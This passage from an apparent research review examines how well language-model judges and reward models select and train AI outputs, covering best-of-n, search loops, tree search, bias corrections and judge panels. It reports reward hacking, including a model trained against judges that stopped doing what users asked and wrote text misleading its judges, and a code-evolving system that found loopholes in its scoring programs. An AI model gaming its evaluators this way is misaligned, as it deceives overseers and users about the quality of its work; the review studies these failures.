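A test on maths problems avoids this uncertainty, because each answer is either correct or incorrect. With 512 problems and four candidates each, a prompted judge achieved 31.8% of the possible gain, so doubtful labels are not the only cause of weak gains. On 300 prompts from RewardBench 2, another benchmark, the share was 86.7%. The result evidently depends heavily on the candidates as well as the judge.

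When Landesberg drew all four candidates from Llama-3.3-70B, as in ordinary best-of-n, and used GPT-4.1-mini as the judge, the share was just 2.2%. The experiment used GPT-5.2's scores as the reference and had only 24 prompts, so the exact figure means little.

### Why breaking ties may not be enough

GPT-5 could give any score from 0 to 100 but used only about 20 different values. Two answers to the same prompt tied about 67% of the time. On 99% of the prompts, at least two answers shared the top score, and the winner was chosen from among them by chance.

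Landesberg calls the coarse scores the main bottleneck, but other results in the paper suggest that having only 20 values is not the main problem. In a simulation, a judge with continuous scores achieved 57.6% of the possible gain. Rounding those scores to 20 levels reduced this to 54.9%, and rounding them to 5 levels reduced it to 40.8%. The bigger problem for GPT-5 is probably that it gives the same few scores to good answers to the same prompt.

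Repeated scoring supports the same conclusion. Averaging five scores for each answer reduced ties for first place from 99% to 29% on a sample of 500 prompts, but the judge's accuracy in finding the best answer rose only from 48.4% to 51.4%.

Direct comparison seemed to do far more. On the 7,000 pairs that GPT-5 judged both ways, separate scores achieved 21.1% of the possible gain and comparisons achieved 61.2%. This figure needs some caution:

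- The judge had to choose between two answers, which is easier than choosing among four.
- In 500 of the pairs, one answer was the deliberately unhelpful one. GPT-5 got nearly all of these right, which raised the average.
- Comparison worked best where it was needed least. Among pairs with tied scores, accuracy ranged from 66.3% when the answers were close in quality to 94.1% when they were far apart.

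When Landesberg tested full round-robins among four answers, comparison did worse than separate scoring:

| Judge | Prompts | Separate scores | Round-robin |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 100 | 26.2% | 12.3% |
| GPT-5 | 40 | 79.8% | 68.6% |

The round-robins also used more than twice as many tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads and writes). These samples are small, though, and GPT-5's 79.8% is hard to reconcile with its 21.0% in the main experiment. The experiments show that good performance on pairs may not carry over to larger pools, but they don't establish that separate scoring is generally better.

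### Ten trained judges on three tasks

Comparison did better in a broader test. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Judges as Evaluators*, introduced JETTS, a benchmark of eight datasets covering maths, programming and instruction following. They tested ten judges with 7 to 70 billion parameters on answers generated by eight other models. The judges had extra training in evaluation, but they still read a prompt and reply in words, which makes them judges rather than reward models.

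In the first task, reranking, the judge chose among ten answers. Nine were random samples. The tenth was the generator's "greedy" answer, which it produces by always taking the most probable next word. Greedy answers tend to be better than random samples and cost only one attempt, so the benchmark uses them as its zero point:

helpfulness = (judge's result − greedy result) / (best possible result − greedy result)

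In the second task, beam search, the judge assessed unfinished answers. The generator wrote ten versions of the next line, the judge kept five, and the generator continued each in two ways. In the third task, revision, the judge criticised the greedy answer, the generator could rewrite it up to nine times, and the judge then chose among all the versions. The score for revision is a ratio, and a value above 1 would mean that revising beat both the greedy answer and ordinary reranking.

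| Scorer | Reranking | Beam search | Revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Critic 70B | 0.177 | 0.132 | not tested |
| SFR-Judge 70B | 0.171 | 0.138 | 0.951 |
| Skywork-Critic 8B | 0.039 | 0.046 | not tested |
| SFR-Judge 8B | 0.035 | 0.001 | 0.941 |
| Themis 8B | −0.149 | −0.021 | 0.996 |
| Best reward model for the task | 0.113 | 0.195 | not tested |
| Random choice | −0.193 | −0.139 | not tested |

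Four of the ten judges had negative scores in reranking, which means a developer would have done better to take the greedy answer. All ten still beat random choice, and the negative scores do not mean that results got worse with more candidates. On Landesberg's scale, where random choice is zero, the best judge's score of 0.177 corresponds to roughly 31% of the possible gain and the best reward model's 0.113 to 26%.

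The judges helped most with instruction following, somewhat less with maths, and mostly made results worse in programming. On the two maths datasets where answers could be counted, no judge reliably beat a majority vote. The best 70B judges beat it mainly when the generator was weak.

Comparing answers in pairs worked better than rating them one at a time on nearly every dataset. The separate ratings ran from 1 to 5, and the judges were lenient, sometimes giving all ten answers the same high rating. The result could then be anywhere from very poor to close to perfect, depending on which of the tied answers was picked. Landesberg's judges scored from 0 to 100, which may be one reason separate scoring worked better there. Comparing ten answers in pairs takes 45 calls to the judge, while rating them separately takes 10.

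In beam search, the best scorer was a reward model with just 7 billion parameters, trained to assess individual steps in maths. Scoring unfinished answers is unusual for these judges, so Zhou and colleagues also had the generator complete each answer before the judge scored it. This helped seven of the ten judges on maths problems but only five on programming.

Revision failed for every judge that could attempt it. Themis, the worst judge at reranking, had the highest ratio, 0.996, partly because the ratio compares revision with the same judge's own reranking, which is a low standard for a poor judge. With Llama 3.1 8B as the generator, the judges most often chose the original answer as the final version. Zhou and colleagues read more than 100 revisions and found that the judges tended to praise wrong answers for being easy to follow and criticise correct ones for minor style issues. Some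 of that criticism led the generator to change a correct answer to a wrong one.

### Larger and more careful judges

Large judges have a fairly clear advantage on JETTS, at least for reranking. Skywork-Critic's helpfulness rose from 0.039 to 0.177 between its 8B and 70B versions, and SFR-Judge's rose from 0.035 to 0.171. On RewardBench, which mostly pairs answers from different models, the two Skywork judges differ by only 4 points. JETTS draws all ten answers from one generator, so a judge can rely less on differences in style between models.

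On maths problems, the judge's size relative to the generator's mattered. Judges about a tenth of the generator's size made results worse on average, and relatively larger ones did better. In instruction following, even small judges helped. In programming, judges did not help on average at any relative size, so using a larger judge does not work for every kind of task.

Vaidya, Jerzak and colleagues (2026) report more discouraging results on causal reasoning in *When Many Answers Are Valid, Voting Fails*. They used questions about diagrams whose arrows show which variables influence which. A typical question asks which variables a researcher should control for to isolate the effect of X on Y. Several answers can be valid, and a program can check each one against the diagram.

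With eight candidates per question, the checking program selected a valid answer 42.1% of the time. Choosing the most common answer scored 11.3 points lower, a Skywork reward model 11.6 points lower, and a prompted judge 14.8 points lower. The program had an advantage because Vaidya and colleagues graded the answers by the same rule it applied. It is fairer to compare the judge with choosing the most common answer, and there the judge scored about 3.5 points lower even though it was given the diagram.

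Qwen2.5-72B, a judge with 72 billion parameters, did about as well as the vote, leading by 0.4 points (95% confidence interval −2.0 to 3.0). This is weak evidence about the effect of judge size, because the two judges belong to different model families and judged different sets of candidates. But it shows that a fairly large judge can fail to improve on counting answers.

Another option is to make the judge work through each answer more carefully. *Sample, Scrutinize and Scale* (2025) includes a prompt that tells the judge to quote a mathematical solution sentence by sentence and comment on each one. The prompt also suggests redoing complicated algebra in small steps. This suits a proof, where a single bad step can invalidate it, but may suit general chat less well. When Landesberg asked a judge to think step by step before scoring, its accuracy on 300 prompts fell from 39% to 35%, a difference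 small enough to be due to chance.

### When more candidates keep helping

The causal reasoning test also measured what happens as the pool grows. For one fine-tuned version of Qwen2.5-7B, the checking program's accuracy rose with every doubling:

| Candidates | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valid answer selected | 20.6% | 29.9% | 38.1% | 44.7% | 51.6% | 57.9% |

Majority voting on the same candidates reached 32.5% and did not improve when the number of candidates rose from 16 to 32. The program's results show that the generator was still producing new valid answers, but voting could not use them.

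The vote can level off like this because the votes for valid answers are split among different sets of variables. Suppose 60% of a generator's answers are valid, divided evenly among four sets, and the other 40% all give the same invalid set. Each valid set then gets about 15% of the votes, so the invalid one wins. A larger sample makes that result more certain. A program that checks validity needs only one valid candidate, and more than 99.9% of eight-candidate samples would contain one.

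A scorer trained to imitate such a program may not have this advantage. Vaidya and colleagues trained a reward model on the checking program's scores and used it to select answers to questions about the size of a causal effect. The reward model selected no better than a majority vote and did not improve with more candidates, while the program's accuracy kept rising towards the highest accuracy possible with those candidates.

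## Experiments on search loops scored by a model

Best-of-n selection stops once the program has chosen a candidate. A search loop gives the winners back to the generator, asks for better versions, scores those, and repeats, so any error in a winner becomes part of the generator's input for the next round.

### What changes when winners seed the next round

Consider a program that can generate 96 candidates and picks winners by the earlier score, which is made up of quality, length and noise in equal parts. If it draws all 96 at once, the winner is on average 1.44 standard deviations above the generator's average in both quality and length. If it instead runs twelve rounds of eight, rewriting the best candidate each time, and the rewrites vary around their parent as widely as first drafts vary around their average, each round adds an average of 0.82 standard deviations to both. After twelve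 rounds, both have risen by about 9.9 standard deviations.

No real answer could keep improving at that rate, but the calculation shows which errors build up. A rewrite inherits its parent's length, so the effect of a length bias grows with every round. Random error doesn't accumulate as long as the program scores each rewrite afresh. (If a parent stays in the running with its old score, one lucky score can hold off better rewrites for several rounds.)

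The best-of-n formulas assume independent candidates, so they apply to a single round at most. If two winners seed a round of eight candidates, a mistake in both winners will probably appear in most of the eight. Wahi points out that a prompt or example kept from an earlier round also changes what the generator writes next.

A loop can also drop good partial solutions, and it rarely returns to them. If a search has a 95% chance of keeping at least one good branch at each of ten steps, it has only about a 60% chance of having one at the end.

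### A coding loop with hidden tests

In September 2026, Gozel (2026), in *Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors*, tested such a loop on four small Python tasks. Each round had four steps:

1. Claude Sonnet 5 writes eight programs.
2. Each program gets a score. Half of it is the pass rate on a set of visible tests, and half is the rating of a prompted judge, Claude Opus 4.8, set up as the documentation of a common evaluation package recommends.
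3. The two highest-scoring programs seed the next round.
4. Hidden tests, which play no part in the selection, measure whether each program is correct.

Each run produced 96 programs over twelve rounds, and Gozel ran each task twice. A program counts as a false success here if it scored at least 0.8 but failed the hidden tests.

One task was to merge intervals that overlap or touch, so that (1, 2) and (2, 3) become (1, 3). In the two runs, 90 and 93 of the 96 programs were false successes. The winning program also merged (1, 2) with (3, 4), which do not touch. The judge identified the line responsible, correctly described what it did, and gave it as a reason for a perfect score. The visible tests did not catch this error because none contained a case on which the faulty program and a correct one would differ.

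The generator and judge seem to have shared the error from the start, since the gap between score and correctness appeared in the first round, before any winner had seeded a later one. The loop therefore didn't produce the error by slowly adapting to the judge. When Gozel asked the judge to solve the task, it succeeded in one of three attempts, and its answers contained versions of the same misconception.

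The loop preserved the mistake. The published averages imply that at least three programs in the first run were fully correct, but none of them became dominant. Gozel had no run with random selection, so it is hard to say whether scoring made the results worse or just failed to improve them.

On a second task, reading durations from text, 37 of the 96 programs were false successes in one run and 41 in the other. In both runs the programs were fully correct by the last round, so a loop can also recover. On the other two tasks, Sonnet wrote correct code from the beginning, and no gap appeared.

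Gozel then repeated the runs with two-step judging. The judge writes its own solution before seeing any candidates, then compares the candidates with that solution.

| Task | Judge | Method | False successes out of 96 | Correctness in the last round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals | Opus 4.8 | One step | 90 and 93 | 0.67 in both runs |
| Intervals | Opus 4.8 | Two steps | 0 and 0 | 1.00 in both runs |
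| Intervals | Haiku 4.5 | One step | 4 (one run) | 1.00 |
| Durations | Opus 4.8 | One step | 37 and 41 | 1.00 in both runs |
| Durations | Opus 4.8 | Two steps | 50 and 75 | 0.96 in one run, 0.67 in the other |

Correctness is the average share of hidden tests passed. Both tasks had three hidden tests, so a program that fails one gets 0.67.

Two-step judging removed the problem on the first task but made it worse on the second. The judge's own solution for durations wrongly accepted malformed text, so a candidate that rejected such text would probably have lost points for differing from it. In one run the programs ended with a correctness of 0.67, the same as the judge's solution, while the score stood at 0.99. Gozel suggests that the loop had settled on the judge's mistake. That may be so, but the match is weaker evidence than it looks, because any program that fails exactly one of three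 tests gets 0.67.

Luck may also have contributed to the success on intervals. If the judge's true success rate on that task is one in three, it would start both runs with a correct solution only one time in nine. But three attempts are too few to estimate the rate precisely, and it may well be higher.

Using a larger judge did not protect against false successes. Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller and cheaper model, solved the interval task in all three attempts and accepted almost no false successes. Replacing the rating with a pass or fail didn't help in the only run with that change, which ended with a score of 1.0 but a correctness of 0.83.

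Four small tasks, one generator and one family of judges say little about how common such failures are. (Gozel is founding a company that assesses automated evaluators, but has published the tests and the record of every run.)

### A research procedure tuned to a judge's ratings

A loop can also rewrite the procedure that produces the answers instead of the answers themselves. It is usually hard to tell whether the new procedure is better. Yang and Shi (2026), in *Selecting LLM-Generated Hypotheses Raises Truth Beyond What an LLM Panel Expects*, avoided this problem by having models propose hypotheses that can be checked against a table.

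One table, NAS-Bench-201, holds the measured accuracy of every network in a family of small neural networks. The other, HPOBench, does the same for training settings. A typical hypothesis is that a change to one part of a network helps more when another part is switched off. On NAS-Bench-201, a hypothesis counts as true if the difference has the same direction on three image datasets and is at least 2 percentage points on each. Of the 1,740 possible hypotheses, 198 pass, so one picked at random would be true 11% of the time.

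The baseline procedure asked a model for ten hypotheses in one call. Claude Opus 5.5 revised this procedure over three rounds, with three variants per round. It could change the instructions, the division of roles, the number of drafts and the rule for choosing among them. A prompted judge, also Opus, rated the resulting hypotheses for novelty and quality, each from 1 to 10, and the goal was a high total.

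Yang and Shi developed the procedure with Claude Sonnet 5.5 on NAS-Bench-201. They then compared it with the baseline in 24 new runs for each of three generators on both tables. The last two columns below come from a later round in which two judges re-rated all the hypotheses.

| Table | Generator | True, baseline | True, tuned procedure | Change in Opus's rating | Change in GPT-6 Astra's rating |
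|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NAS-Bench-201 | Sonnet 5.5 | 79% | 43% | +0.67 | +0.04 |
| NAS-Bench-201 | Opus 5.5 | 87% | 28% | +0.62 | 0.00 |
| NAS-Bench-201 | GPT-6 Astra | 69% | 26% | +0.67 | +0.33 |
| HPOBench | Sonnet 5.5 | 82% | 43% | +1.42 | +0.29 |
| HPOBench | Opus 5.5 | 90% | 42% | +1.92 | +0.33 |
| HPOBench | GPT-6 Astra | 89% | 35% | +0.46 | +0.33 |

The share of true hypotheses fell by 46–68%, while the rating the loop optimized rose in all six rows. The main reason for the fall is that the tuned instructions forbade two kinds of hypothesis "because experts find them obvious", and those were the kinds most often true. On HPOBench, the tuned procedure proposed only one kind of hypothesis, and the share of true hypotheses also fell within that kind, from 80–96% under the baseline to 35–43%.

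The judge was not obviously wrong. Yang and Shi had it rate novelty, and a claim that other models rate as doubtful is both more novel and less likely to be true. The second judge also rated the tuned hypotheses as more novel, by about one point, but rated their quality lower by nearly as much. So it seems that the loop found a real trade-off between novelty and quality, and that the first judge's scores reflected too little of the loss of quality. Ratings of individual runs also barely correlated when the same judge repeated them, so only the averages are very informative.

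These findings concern one procedure from one tuning run. Only nine variants were enough, perhaps because the model that revised the procedure could read the scored examples and infer what the judge scored highly. Blind selection among random changes would probably have needed many more.

The same study includes a case where selection did not lower accuracy. In another tuning run, the loop optimized for true hypotheses that other models had doubted, checking their truth against the table. The resulting procedure asks Sonnet for 30 hypotheses and then, in a separate call, has it keep ten. On NAS-Bench-201, 83% of the hypotheses it kept were true, compared with 79% under the baseline and 74% in a second batch of baseline runs. The study tested whether accuracy fell, not whether it rose, so the small gain is best read as no loss of accuracy.

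The selection improved the kind of hypothesis more than the error rate. Relative to the baseline, it gave about 1.8 more true hypotheses per run than a panel of other models would have predicted. Random choices from the same sets of 30 did much worse on this measure, so the second call helped. That call instructed Sonnet to keep claims that it believes and others doubt, but Sonnet kept claims that it rated as less likely when asked separately.

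This result also has narrow support, since it comes from one generator and one table. The procedure kept 240 hypotheses, but only 93 of them are distinct, and a few repeated ones account for much of the gain. The comparison is still instructive because both procedures use a model, but one was tuned on scores from the table and the other on scores from a judge.

### Tree search with unreliable scores for partial solutions

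A tree search scores solutions before they are finished, so a bad score does more harm than in best-of-n. The studies below used trained reward models, which are often called verifiers in the papers' titles and text. The closest evidence on prompted judges comes from the beam search experiments in JETTS, where they helped less than a small reward model did.

Yu, Li and Wang (2025), in *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning*, compared beam search with sampling complete solutions. They counted a problem as solved if at least one of the final solutions was correct. Beam search did much better with a single final solution, by more than 20 percentage points in some settings, but worse in every setting with 32. This deficit was larger on harder problems. With one reward model on competition maths, it grew from 3 points at the easiest level to 24 at the hardest.

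To find out why, they took failed searches and completed each partial solution several times. They counted a partial solution as viable if any completion reached the right answer. In 77–89% of the failed searches, the generator had produced viable partial solutions at some step, but the reward model ranked all of them too low to be kept. This is the most direct evidence that early scoring errors eliminate good branches. The exact percentages are less certain, since a flawed partial solution can reach the right answer by luck.

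Counting any correct solution also favours plain sampling, because someone who needs one answer still has to pick it out of the 32. In *Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs*, Cinquin, Pleiss and Kristiadi (2025) compared methods by the single answer each one selects, using one generator, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, and its matching reward model on 23 sets of maths problems. Best-of-8 got 72.7% right on average, beam search 71.9% and Monte Carlo tree search 71.2%. The differences between these three were not statistically significant, but the tree searches generated considerably more text. A greedier method, which always extended the partial solution with the highest score, got 46.0%.

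The scores were less reliable earlier in a solution. Their correlation with the correctness of the final answer was about 0.5 near the end and about 0.37 ten steps before that. Best-of-n uses only the scores of finished solutions. So did Monte Carlo tree search as Cinquin and colleagues ran it, which may be why it ranked highest among the tree searches.

Unstable scores waste effort even when the search loses no good branch. Wang, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Get Lost in the Trees*, scored ten correct solutions to each problem in a set of school maths problems. Solutions to the same problem often got very different scores, especially if it was hard. A search that follows such scores keeps switching between branches and leaves many unfinished, or gets stuck in one. It also spends time on duplicate steps, such as 3 + 4 = 7 and 4 + 3 = 7.

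Merging the duplicates cut the text generated by one search method by nearly two thirds and raised accuracy from 82.4% to 83.6%. Also making the scores steadier, by using a different training method and averaging several reward models, raised accuracy to 85.2%. Best-of-n reached 81.9% with about the same compute. Tree search can therefore be worth using, at least on school maths, but most of its gain over best-of-n came from these two changes. Without them, the same search beat best-of-n by only half a point while generating three times as much text.

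### Reported gains and who measured them

Several papers report large improvements from search loops in which a model is the only judge. Whether these results are believable depends on what was used to measure the improvement.

*Evolution without an Oracle* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2025) splits a request into separate requirements and has GPT-4o judge whether a solution meets each one. A smaller model, GPT-4.1-nano, writes four solutions and revises the better ones for three rounds, using the judge's comments. On a benchmark of reasoning and planning tasks, the average rating rose from 4.28 to 4.90 out of 5. On a chart-drawing benchmark, where GPT-4.1-mini gave the starting point, it rose from 46 to 60 out of 100. In both cases the judge used in the loop also gave the final rating, so these results show that the loop raised that judge's ratings.

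For software tasks, the reported share of requirements met rose from 48.5% after the first round to 61.9% after three more, while the share of tasks solved completely fell from 3.64% to 1.82%. The benchmark has 55 tasks, so the number solved fell from two to one, which could easily be chance. That drop neither shows that the loop did harm nor confirms the gain in requirements met.

*JET* (Teng, Cai and An, 2026) is a much better test because it had a separate measure that the loop could not access. GPT-5.5 revised a program that controls an AI agent in a simulated online shop. The shop calculates a reward from 0 to 1 for how well each purchase fits the request. Teng and colleagues hid this reward during 40 rounds of revision and looked at it only afterwards. They also tried the final programs on new shopping tasks.

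| What scored the programs | True reward at the start | After 40 rounds | On new tasks | Perfect purchases on new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, the model revising them | 0.304 | 0.614 | 0.626 | 24.8% |
| Judge with a fixed rubric | 0.306 | 0.697 | 0.701 | 37.2% |
| Judge tuned on labelled tasks | 0.315 | 0.780 | 0.792 | 50.6% |

The true reward doubled even when the model scored its own revisions. The starting program was poor, which left many improvements that a rough judge could recognise. When the loop started from a good program, the fixed-rubric judge raised the reward only from 0.626 to 0.659, and the tuned judge raised it to 0.695. Averaging each score over 500 shopping tasks probably also helped, because many of the errors on single tasks could cancel out.

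Teng and colleagues developed the tuned judge on clothing purchases with known rewards, then used it unchanged on other kinds of goods. Much of what it learned was ordinary code, and a version that never called a language model predicted the rewards just as well. The first two rows are therefore better evidence about prompted judges in general.

The judge mattered mainly through the programs that its feedback led GPT-5.5 to write. If the fixed-rubric loop had ended with a perfect choice among all its programs, its reward would have risen only from 0.697 to about 0.705, which closes a tenth of the gap to the tuned judge. In one-shot best-of-n, a judge's mistakes can only affect the choice. In a loop like this one, they also affect what there is to choose from. (With five runs per condition, the smaller differences in this study are uncertain.)

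Reports from working systems are less encouraging. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes months of running loops that rewrote prompts for reviewing contracts and code. One rewrite made the reviewer phrase its reasons the way the judge preferred. The judge then accepted 80.0% of the reasons, up from 23.1%, but the problems the reviewer flagged were no more accurate. A loop without a separate measure of accuracy would have recorded this rewrite as a large improvement.

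Exact scoring programs also have weaknesses. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that, according to users of AlphaEvolve, a Google system that evolves code against such programs, the system often found loopholes in them. In one user's run, it redefined what the length of a list means. Replacing a judge with a program therefore removes the judge's biases, but people still need to check what the score rewards.

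### Training against a judge

The loops above change only the generator's prompt or starting material. Reinforcement learning changes the generator's weights, making it more likely to write whatever the judge scores highly. Wahi notes that some of a model's possible behaviours are so improbable that no realistic number of samples would contain them. Best-of-n will almost never select such behaviours, but training can make them routine.

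Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, adapted the design that Gao and colleagues had used for reward models. They treated GPT-OSS-120B's ratings as the measure of true quality and trained smaller Qwen3 models to imitate them. They then used the Qwen3 models as judges and trained three other models on the judges' scores.

Small judges that gave a score without reasoning first led to ordinary overoptimization. Their scores climbed to nearly the maximum, while GPT-OSS-120B's ratings rose and then fell. A larger judge delayed the fall but didn't prevent it. These judges had agreed well with GPT-OSS-120B on ordinary answers, almost as well as the reasoning judges did, so testing agreement before training would have given little warning.

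The small judges that reasoned first did not solve the problem, although GPT-OSS-120B's ratings kept rising too. Liu and colleagues read 100 answers from one of the trained models and found that it had stopped doing what users asked and had learned to write text that misled the judges. Its text also misled GPT-4.1, which had no part in the training. As the judge on another benchmark, GPT-4.1 preferred this model's creative writing to a much stronger model's about 90% of the time.

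Training a small model on only one judge exposed a weakness that several judges share, so asking a second judge is an unreliable way to confirm a gain. Hidden tests, a table of measured results or a human reader would be harder to exploit in the same way.

A second judge still helps when it has different weaknesses. In *Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to solve maths problems in a variety of ways, with a Qwen model judging how many different approaches its solutions used. Variety fell by 18% according to Qwen, but by 38% according to GPT-5.2, which took no part in the training and had agreed with human readers on 85% of test pairs. GPT-5.2 rated the solutions as more varied than Qwen did before training, but as less varied within the first few steps.

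## Trials of corrections

Each correction works on one kind of error. Having a judge compare two answers in both orders removes its preference for a position, but not a mistake it makes in both orders. Adding judges reduces only the errors they don't share. If the only problem is that the pool is too large, a developer can select less aggressively without changing the judge.

### Averaging over orders

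To correct for position bias, a program runs the judge on two answers in both orders and averages the results. In the earlier log-odds model, averaging cancels the position effect β and leaves only the preference θ.

The result of averaging over the two orders depends on whether the program averages probabilities or log-odds. With the position bias estimated for Claude Haiku 4.5 and a slightly better answer A (θ = 0.3), the judge chooses A with a probability of 1.6% when A comes first and 99.5% when it comes second. Averaging these probabilities gives 50.6%, which barely favours A. Averaging the log-odds and converting back gives 65%, the figure for a judge with no position bias. If the program has only the verdicts, the two nearly always conflict and provide almost no information about which answer is better.

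This correction doubles the number of calls and leaves every other bias in place. Correcting for the layout of a rubric takes even more calls, since a five-point scale has five rotations.

### Adjusting for length

Length adjustment estimates how much the score rises with length and subtracts that amount. The estimate can be right on average and still wrong for best-of-n. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) tested one published adjustment on five reward models. Across all answers to a set of general requests, the adjustment reduced the average strength of the correlation between score and length from 0.316 to 0.037.

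Among answers to the same prompt, the four most capable reward models now favoured shorter answers, and for three of them the correlation between score and length was stronger than the original one. On school maths problems, all five models now favoured longer answers, four of them more strongly than before. In one case, best-of-n accuracy on these problems fell by 3.6 percentage points.

A length correction can be too large if it is estimated across different prompts. Suppose that prompts calling for long answers also tend to get higher scores, so that over all answers 100 extra words go with 2 extra points. Among answers to the same prompt, 100 extra words may add only 0.5 points. Subtracting 2 points per 100 words then leaves a net penalty of 1.5 points per 100 words, and best-of-n starts to select for brevity. A correction for best-of-n should therefore be estimated from differences between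 answers to the same prompt.

### Multicalibration

Multicalibration corrects several biases at once by comparing the judge's confidence with human choices. Suppose people choose the longer answer only 65% of the time when the judge is 80% confident in it. The correction lowers the judge's confidence to about 65% for such pairs. It makes similar adjustments for other groups, such as pairs in which one answer comes from the judge's own model family.

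CaLLM, a system described in *A CallM Judge Is a Better Judge* (2026), can also find groups that nobody has named:

1. Collect pairs of answers with the judge's stated confidence and a human preference for each pair.
2. Convert both answers into numerical representations of their content and take the difference.
3. Search these differences for groups of pairs where confidence and human choices diverge, and adjust the confidence until no large gap remains.
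4. Apply the same adjustments to new pairs.

The test used Meta's Muse-Glimmer-30B as a prompted judge on five datasets. CaLLM reduced the median calibration error by 64% for position, 60% for length and 46% for model family. The best reductions from other methods, which included averaging over orders and length control, were 36%, 22% and 31%. The judge's accuracy rose by 4.6 percentage points on average. Specifying for CaLLM which pairs differed in position or length reduced the remaining errors, by about a third on average for length.

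Some of the gain in accuracy may have little to do with bias. CaLLM learns from human preferences and from the content of the answers, so it is partly a new preference model added to the judge. Most of the simpler methods had neither advantage. (It did beat several methods that learned from the same labels but applied one correction to every pair.)

CaLLM is limited mainly by its labels. The datasets contained between 709 and 73,900 labelled pairs, and CaLLM did best on the large ones. On RewardBench, where the judge had little position bias, averaging over the two presentation orders worked better than CaLLM. Its corrections also reflect the preferences of the people who supplied the labels, so if they give too much credit for length, the corrected judge will too. CaLLM has been tried only on pairs, so its effect on which response wins in a large pool is unknown.

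### When removing one bias strengthens another

Suppose a score adds equal bonuses for length and for a confident tone:

score = Q + L + C + noise

If all four parts vary independently with a standard deviation of 1, the winner among 16 candidates is 0.88 standard deviations above average in quality, length and confidence. Removing the length bonus corrects the length bias and raises the winner's quality to 1.02 standard deviations above average, but it also raises the winner's confidence to the same level.

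Lamparth and colleagues call this shift "bias substitution" and found a harmful case in reinforcement learning. They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct against a Skywork reward model, with and without a per-token penalty. The figures below compare training without the penalty to training with the largest penalty.

| Measure | No length penalty | Largest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average length, in tokens | 204 | 170 |
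| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| How well confidence separates right from wrong answers (0.5 is chance) | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on open trivia questions | 56% | 41% |

Accuracy on multiple-choice questions did not change, so a developer who checked only length and multiple-choice accuracy would have seen only an improvement. Training without the penalty did not change confidence or trivia accuracy, which suggests that the penalty caused the damage to both. However, the penalty was a fixed amount rather than an estimate of the actual length bias, so part of the damage may be ordinary overcorrection.

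Other traits could take the place of confidence. Lamparth and colleagues examined 14,375 replies by eight models to people whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong. Replies that sided with those people were about 125 characters shorter than the others, so a length penalty could also favour flattery. But they found no significant increase in flattery in the training experiment.

Lamparth and colleagues prove that no test on a fixed set of ordinary answers can reliably tell a successful correction from a substitution or an overcorrection, even if the test includes the true quality of every answer. The same corrected score can have different effects on different generators, because each produces different answers to select from. They therefore recommend running the corrected reward model in best-of-n or training with at least two generators, and measuring length, confidence and flattery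 in the results. None of the 30 published corrections they surveyed came with enough evidence to rule out substitution.

### How much a panel can remove

The verification experiments of Lu and colleagues suggested that a judge from a different model family helps with mistakes peculiar to the generator's family. A panel extends this idea by averaging the scores of several judges. Averaging removes less error when the judges' errors are more strongly correlated.

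Suppose each of J judges has an error with variance *v*, and any two errors have correlation ρ. The variance of their sum contains J variances, each equal to *v*, and J(J − 1) covariances, each equal to ρ*v*. Dividing the sum by J to get the average divides its variance by J²:

variance of the average error = (J*v* + J(J − 1)ρ*v*)/J² = *v*(ρ + (1 − ρ)/J)

The second term shrinks as the panel grows, but the first does not. The table gives the remaining variance as a multiple of *v*.

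| Judges | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.2 | ρ = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 0.47 | 0.60 |
| 9 | 0.11 | 0.29 | 0.47 |
| Unlimited | 0 | 0.20 | 0.40 |

With ρ = 0.4, averaging nine judges leaves an error variance of 0.47*v*, about the same as averaging two independent judges. In the bell-curve model of selection, if *v* equals the variance of true quality, a single judge achieves 71% of the possible gain, nine judges with ρ = 0.4 achieve 83%, and nine independent judges would achieve 95%.

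A correlation of 0.4 between judges is realistic. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measured an average of 0.391 among nine judges, which makes them equivalent to 2.18 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 items (5.1% of the test), while independent errors would be expected to produce fewer than one such item.

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* compared panels of prompted judges on 400 pairs from RewardBench and 300 pairs from the safety dataset PKU-SafeRLHF. The correlations and equivalent numbers of independent judges below are for RewardBench.

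| Panel | Error correlation | Equivalent independent judges | Majority accuracy, RewardBench | Majority accuracy, PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five open-weight judges | 0.20 | 2.8 | 70.5% | 69.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 0.56 | 1.4 | 93.3% | 68.0% |
| These three plus three Gemini models | 0.44 | 1.9 | 90.0% | 67.3% |
| All eleven | 0.19 | 3.8 | 91.5% | 71.3% |

The three strongest judges came from three companies, but they all made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. The errors of strong and open-weight judges were barely correlated (0.07 on average), so mixing the two produced the most independent panel. That panel was the most accurate on the safety dataset but not on RewardBench, where the weak judges lowered accuracy more than their independence raised it, so a low correlation alone doesn't justify adding a judge.

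Changing the type of judge may not help much either. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, compared prompted judges with two classifiers that return probabilities for a fixed set of answers instead of writing text. When one classifier, Jev, was confidently wrong, 96.0% of the prompted judges' verdicts repeated its error, about twice the rate expected if errors were independent. Passing a classifier's uncertain cases to a comparable prompted judge saved money but improved accuracy by at most 2.7 points over the best single judge, even with the cut-off chosen in hindsight.

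More complex ways of combining scores have added little so far. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) used five learned scorers, apparently reward models rather than prompted judges, to choose among 32 answers to school maths problems. Choosing the answer with the highest average score gave a correct answer on 10.0% of 120 test problems. Ranking answers by their lowest score, penalising disagreement between scorers, and weighting scorers by their correlations each reached 10.8%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

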